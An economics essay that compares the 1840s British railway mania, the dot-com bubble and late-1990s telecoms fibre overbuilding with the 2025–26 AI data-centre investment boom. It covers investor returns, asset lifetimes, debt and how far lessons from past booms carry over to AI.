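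In 1843 the London and South Western Railway ran the only line from London to Southampton, a journey of 80 miles. By 1850 a passenger could take the Great Western to Basingstoke and use the London and South Western for only the last 32 miles. This route was about 8 miles longer, but the Great Western could make up for that by charging less.

Campbell and Turner describe the railways' expansion as a prisoner's dilemma. Shareholders would have done best if no company had expanded, but each company was better off expanding if its rivals did. They calculated that the established railways would have faced more competition in 1850 if they had stood still while rivals built the same lines. The companies most exposed to competition also expanded most. Companies with bigger networks earned higher returns on capital, but that comparison covers only 17 companies, and profitable companies may have found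 it easier to grow.

McCartney (2024) disagrees in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, arguing that the established railways began the expansion themselves in 1843–44 and so were not simply defending themselves against newcomers. He also links their high returns to rights issues, in which a company offers new shares to its existing shareholders, usually below the market price.

Suppose a railway's £100 shares trade at £160 because each pays £7.20 a year. It offers each shareholder a new share for £100 to fund a branch line. If the market assumes the branch will be as profitable as the main line, the new share also sells for £160, and a shareholder who sells it makes £60 before the branch opens. If the branch then earns nothing, much of the loss falls on the buyer. The gap in returns between old and new lines was about this large at the York and North Midland, which in 1850 earned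 10.1% on its original network and lost 0.3% on the lines it added in the mania.

Both explanations could be true, for different companies or for the same company at different times. The history of the railways also weakens a common argument about AI, that overbuilding is unlikely to hurt much because highly profitable companies are paying for most of it. Established, profitable railways carried out most of the expansion in the 1840s, and they never again paid dividends close to those of the boom.

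### Who sold early, and who was left holding shares

Investors in a proposed railway paid a 10% deposit and promised the rest in instalments, known as calls. In return they received a certificate that they could sell. If a £50 share required a £5 deposit and the certificate sold for £8, the subscriber made 60% before anyone had laid any track. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found that the greatest gains went to subscribers who bought before a company's shares were listed. The certificate worked much like an option, except that the subscriber could remain liable for later calls even after selling it, which may have put some people off selling.

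The subscription lists that companies had to give Parliament suggest that insiders did not simply use these certificates to cheat clergymen and widows. Women and clergymen supplied only 1.2% of the capital, while merchants supplied 30.7%. Railway directors and promoters invested large sums, and their investments performed no better than those of other experienced people. The lists record only the original subscribers, though, so they can't show who bought the shares later.

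Charlotte Brontë described one of the losses in a letter. Her shares in the York and North Midland Railway originally cost £50 and had risen to £120. By late 1849 they were worth £20, and she doubted they would pay a dividend.

Britain kept the railways. Odlyzko (2016) notes that people at the time and historians since have thought the network inefficient, but thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse one.

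### Dot-com shares and the missing pessimists

Shares in internet companies rose more than tenfold between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost all of those gains by the end of the year. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) explain in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* that prices at the peak made sense only if the average internet company grew faster than some of the fastest-growing companies in history, and if investors required no return for decades. Slides for the same study put the required growth in earnings at about 3,000% over ten years, or about 41% a year, even if the companies already had the profit margins of established businesses. Those prices are hard to defend as reasonable guesses, and few investors today assume anything comparable about the large technology companies.

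Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania* (2003), tested Edward Miller's idea that prices rise too high when pessimists can't bet against a share. A short seller leaves the proceeds of the sale with the share's lender, who pays interest on them. The lender can pay less when many people want to borrow the share. In February 2000 lenders paid an average of 5.4% on ordinary shares and 4.3% on internet shares, and almost nothing on the internet shares that were hardest to borrow. There was similar evidence in the options market, where prices diverged from share prices more often for internet companies. Such gaps shouldn't occur if investors can sell short freely.

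An extra cost of about 1% a year would not deter someone who thought a share would halve. Ofek and Richardson treat the low interest rates mainly as a sign that lendable shares were scarce. The risk that prices would keep rising was probably a bigger deterrent. Someone who sold short $100 of the internet index at the end of November 1998 would have been down $315 a year later. At the end of April 2000, after the index had lost more than half its value in two months, they would still have been down $115.

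Many existing shareholders might have sold, but most could not at first, because founders, employees and early investors usually agree not to sell for about six months after a company lists. Ofek and Richardson studied what happened when these bans ended at 305 internet companies. In the two days around the end of the ban, the companies' shares fell by about 2% relative to other internet shares, and trading more than doubled. The average number of insiders selling each month rose from less than one per company to about four, and stayed high for at least six months. Before the crash, the shares did up to a third worse than the internet index in the months after the ban ended.

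By the summer of 2000 the bans on selling had expired for almost $300 billion of shares, about a quarter of what internet companies were worth in February. Ofek and Richardson think these sellers overwhelmed the optimistic buyers and helped burst the bubble. The timing fits, but everyone knew in advance when the bans would end, so informed buyers should have allowed for the extra supply. After the crash, shares no longer did worse once a ban ended. That could mean the optimists had already left, as Ofek and Richardson suggest, or that the pattern was never very reliable.

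Early holders of AI shares could have a similar effect. Two days after Anthropic went public, the shares its existing owners had kept were worth around $1.45 trillion.

### The hedge funds that bought anyway

Well-informed investors do not always try to correct an inflated price. Brunnermeier and Nagel examined the US shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers in 1998–2000. Expensive technology companies made up a larger part of the managers' portfolios than of the whole market, and the gap was widest in September 1999, about six months before the peak. The funds' returns suggest that they were not secretly betting against the same shares.

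The managers also tended to cut their holdings of a company before its price fell, and to move into other technology shares that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. They had no such advantage in other industries, so general skill at picking shares is a poor explanation. Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory fits better because it predicts that informed traders will ride a bubble until they think enough others are about to sell. Tiger Management was one of the few large managers who stayed out, and it closed before the crash.

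Brunnermeier and Nagel studied only a small group and call their work a clinical study. Later research on a wider set of investors supports their findings. In *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu found that institutions bought more of the newly available technology shares than individuals did as prices rose. Hedge funds were the most aggressive buyers. When prices began to fall in March 2000, institutions sold and individuals bought faster than before.

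This seems to conflict with Ofek and Richardson, who found that institutions owned a smaller part of internet companies than of other companies. Both findings can be true, because Ofek and Richardson looked at who owned internet shares, while the other study looked at who was buying technology shares, a broader category. Together, the findings suggest that individuals paid for much of the boom, while professional investors had a better idea of when to sell.

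The dot-com companies left few buildings or machines behind, but some of the companies lasted. Odlyzko points out that investors kept funding new search engines when most people in the industry thought search didn't matter, and that Google came out of this period.

### Fibre that nobody lit

Telecoms companies, unlike most dot-coms, spent heavily on physical assets. Executives at WorldCom's internet business UUNET told audiences that traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate it would grow nearly 13-fold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three years. Internet traffic was actually doubling roughly every year, which is eightfold growth in three years. A network planned for the claimed growth would have had about 250 times the capacity it needed after three years.

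Several companies built national networks for the same imagined customers. New equipment also let each strand of fibre carry many more signals, so capacity grew even faster than the amount of cable. Odlyzko thinks the mistake was more glaring than the railway investors', because a very simple comparison of capacity with demand would have revealed it.

Suppliers made it easier to keep building by lending to their customers. Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecoms company that used its products. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent had booked sales that its own credit helped to pay for, as happens in circular deals today. Unlike Winstar, Anthropic has large revenue from its own customers.

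Telecoms companies also swapped capacity with one another. When two companies each sell the other $100 million of fibre capacity, the payments cancel out. But if each reports the $100 million as revenue at once and spreads the cost of what it bought over 20 years, each reports an extra $95 million of profit in the first year. Global Crossing and Qwest both made swaps of this kind, and Qwest later removed such revenue from its accounts.

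A widely quoted estimate from the period put the share of US fibre in use at less than 3%. That makes the waste look larger than it was, because most of the cost of a long-distance line is digging the trench, and it makes sense to lay many spare strands at once. An unused strand costs little, whereas an idle AI chip costs as much as a busy one. But the low figure shows that the companies could not charge enough to recover the cost of the network.

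360networks went bankrupt in 2001, and Global Crossing and WorldCom followed in 2002. Global Crossing's founder, Gary Winnick, had already sold more than $700 million of shares. The company listed assets of $22 billion when it filed for bankruptcy, but in 2003 the Singaporean company ST Telemedia bought about 61% of it for $250 million. Lenders and later shareholders had paid for the network, which the new owner could run cheaply.

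### Do bubbles leave something useful?

Defenders of bubbles have events like that sale in mind. The economist Carlota Perez argues in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* that a new technology typically spreads in two periods. In the first, financiers pour money into infrastructure faster than anyone can use it, and there is a crash. In the second, businesses learn to use what the boom built, and most of the benefits arrive. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber's 2024 book *Boom* adds that bubbles can help people coordinate. Nobody wants to build a power plant without customers or a factory without power, but if everyone is excited at once, people may build both. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, applied these ideas to AI in late 2025.

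The argument is persuasive about how useful assets can survive a crash, but it doesn't show that they were worth what they cost. Suppose investors spend $10 billion on a network, and a new owner buys it out of bankruptcy for $1 billion. The new owner sets prices that just cover that $1 billion, and customers gain $7 billion in benefits beyond what they pay. The network has produced $8 billion of value for $10 billion, so the money would have been better spent elsewhere. If customers had gained $12 billion, the boom would have been good for society even though the original investors lost $9 billion. Few historical accounts measure that gain carefully. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) put the optimistic version of the railway story to the historians William Quinn and John Turner, and to Odlyzko, who were less optimistic.

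AI has a further problem, because chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway track or fibre. Suppose a crash comes five years after companies spend $100 billion. If the money went on railways that last 30 years, they would have 25 years of use left, equivalent to about $83 billion of the original cost. If $60 billion went on chips that last six years and $40 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 20, about $40 billion would be left. If the chips lasted only three years, $30 billion would be left, all of it in buildings and power equipment. Thompson accepts that the chips won't last and expects new power supplies and chip factories to be the more durable benefit.

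The short life of AI chips also has an advantage. Railway shareholders faced competition from excess track for decades because it stayed in place. If AI companies bought too many chips and then stopped, most of the excess would be gone in about five years. Investors would still have lost the money, but the surviving companies could recover sooner.

### Returns after investment booms

*Surviving the AI Capex Boom* (October 2025), by Kai Wu, founder of the investment firm Sparkline, looks beyond two or three famous booms and sorts US companies by how fast their assets grew in the previous year. Since 1963, shares in the fastest-growing fifth have returned 8.4 percentage points a year less than shares in the slowest-growing fifth. If the slow growers earned 10% a year, $100 invested in them would become $161 in five years, and $100 invested in the fast growers would become about $108.

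Wu found similar results for capital spending since the end of 1995. Companies that increased it quickly did worse than others in the same industry, in all ten sectors and all three world regions he studied. The pattern was strongest after the dot-com crash but also appeared at other times.

This is better evidence than a few memorable disasters, but it is hard to apply to the hyperscalers. The main calculations ignore trading costs and give every company the same weight, so a small mining firm counts as much as Microsoft. As with GMO's similar finding, low returns after heavy investment don't necessarily mean that companies wasted the money. Wu also has an interest in the conclusion, because his firm sells the kind of investment he recommends, in cheaper companies that need less capital.

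Wu's figures for AI quickly became outdated, with revenue growth easing his concern and capital spending adding to it. He put AI revenue at about $20 billion and said it would have to grow 100-fold to reach the $2 trillion a year that the consultancy Bain thought data centres would need by 2030. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of $100 billion, so the remaining increase was at most 20-fold. Wu was also alarmed that some technology companies were about to spend 21% to 35% of their revenue on capital projects, but Meta spent 54% in the third quarter of 2026.

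A rough version of Odlyzko's stadium test can also be applied to Bain's target. Two trillion dollars would be about 6% of US output, or less than 2% of the world's. Railway investors needed more than 10% of the output of the one country their trains served. The AI target is enormous, but not impossible in the way the railway target was.

### The booms side by side

The table leaves out the dot-com companies because they built so little.

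| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, late 1990s | AI data centres, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly investment as a share of output** | 6.7% at the peak in 1847 | A little over 1% | A little over 2% for the four largest spenders |
| **Debt** | Mostly shares, which individuals paid for in instalments | Heavy borrowing, including from equipment suppliers | Largely cash from other businesses, with fast-growing debt; neoclouds and many developers borrow heavily |
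| **Asset life** | About 30 years | Decades for fibre, about seven years for the equipment | About three to six years for chips, 20 for buildings |
| **Use of capacity** | Heavy traffic, but receipts per mile fell by almost a third | Less than 3% of fibre in use, on one estimate | Nearly sold out, with some chips waiting for power |

The telecoms figure assumes that companies spent the same amount each year from 1996 to 2000, adding up to the $500 billion or more that Sparkline reports. That total probably includes much besides fibre, since Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks at around $100 billion.

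AI spending looks larger when adjusted for how quickly the assets wear out. Sparkline converts each boom to a 30-year asset life and assumes that all AI assets last five years, which multiplies AI spending by six. By that measure, the AI boom was already the biggest of the three in 2025. The adjustment is too large because about two-fifths of the money goes on longer-lived buildings and power equipment. Allowing for those, $100 billion of AI investment loses about $14 billion of value a year, compared with $3.3 billion for the same investment in railways, so the multiplier should be about four. This year's AI spending, at 2.3% of US output, would then be equivalent to spending nearly 10% on railways, which is still more than Britain spent in 1847.

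Total spending also looks similar. Odlyzko estimated in 2010 that spending in the whole railway mania was equivalent to about $4 trillion in the US economy of that year, or 28% of a year's output. Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast for AI of 3.63% a year for eight years adds up to 29%, though most of that money has not yet been spent.

AI is in a better position than telecoms was on debt and capacity, but the history of the railways is a reason not to rely too much on either advantage. The railways also had profitable owners and plenty of traffic, but they suffered because they had paid so much for each new mile.

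### Few cases, picked because they ended badly

Three booms are a very small sample, and two of them happened in the same country in the same years. People also choose them because they ended badly. Suppose there have been twenty big infrastructure booms and five were disasters for investors. If writers remember all five disasters but only one of the other fifteen, it will seem that five booms in six fail, when the true figure is one in four. Wu's comparison of thousands of companies and the study of 40 steep rises in industry share prices avoid this problem because their cases were not chosen by outcome.

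Britain's previous railway boom, in the 1830s, is often forgotten. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes it as huge and wildly speculative, with investment equivalent to about $2 trillion in the US economy, yet profitable for investors. Share prices collapsed in 1837, and someone judging the boom in 1838 would have called it a disaster. A few years later the lines opened, many of them did well, and people decided that the boom had ended too soon.

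Forecasters can also be much too cautious. In the early 1980s McKinsey predicted that the United States would have 800,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was more than 100 million.

Odlyzko thinks railways' success in the 1830s helped cause their failure in the 1840s. Investors had seen railway revenue grow about tenfold and the sceptics proved wrong, so another tenfold increase seemed reasonable and new warnings were easy to dismiss. But by 1845 railway revenue exceeded 1% of the country's output, which made growing tenfold again much harder. Low AI forecasts have also been wrong lately, which is a good reason to take high forecasts seriously. It is weaker evidence about the next tenfold increase, which would take OpenAI and Anthropic to $1 trillion of annualised revenue, or about 3% of US output.
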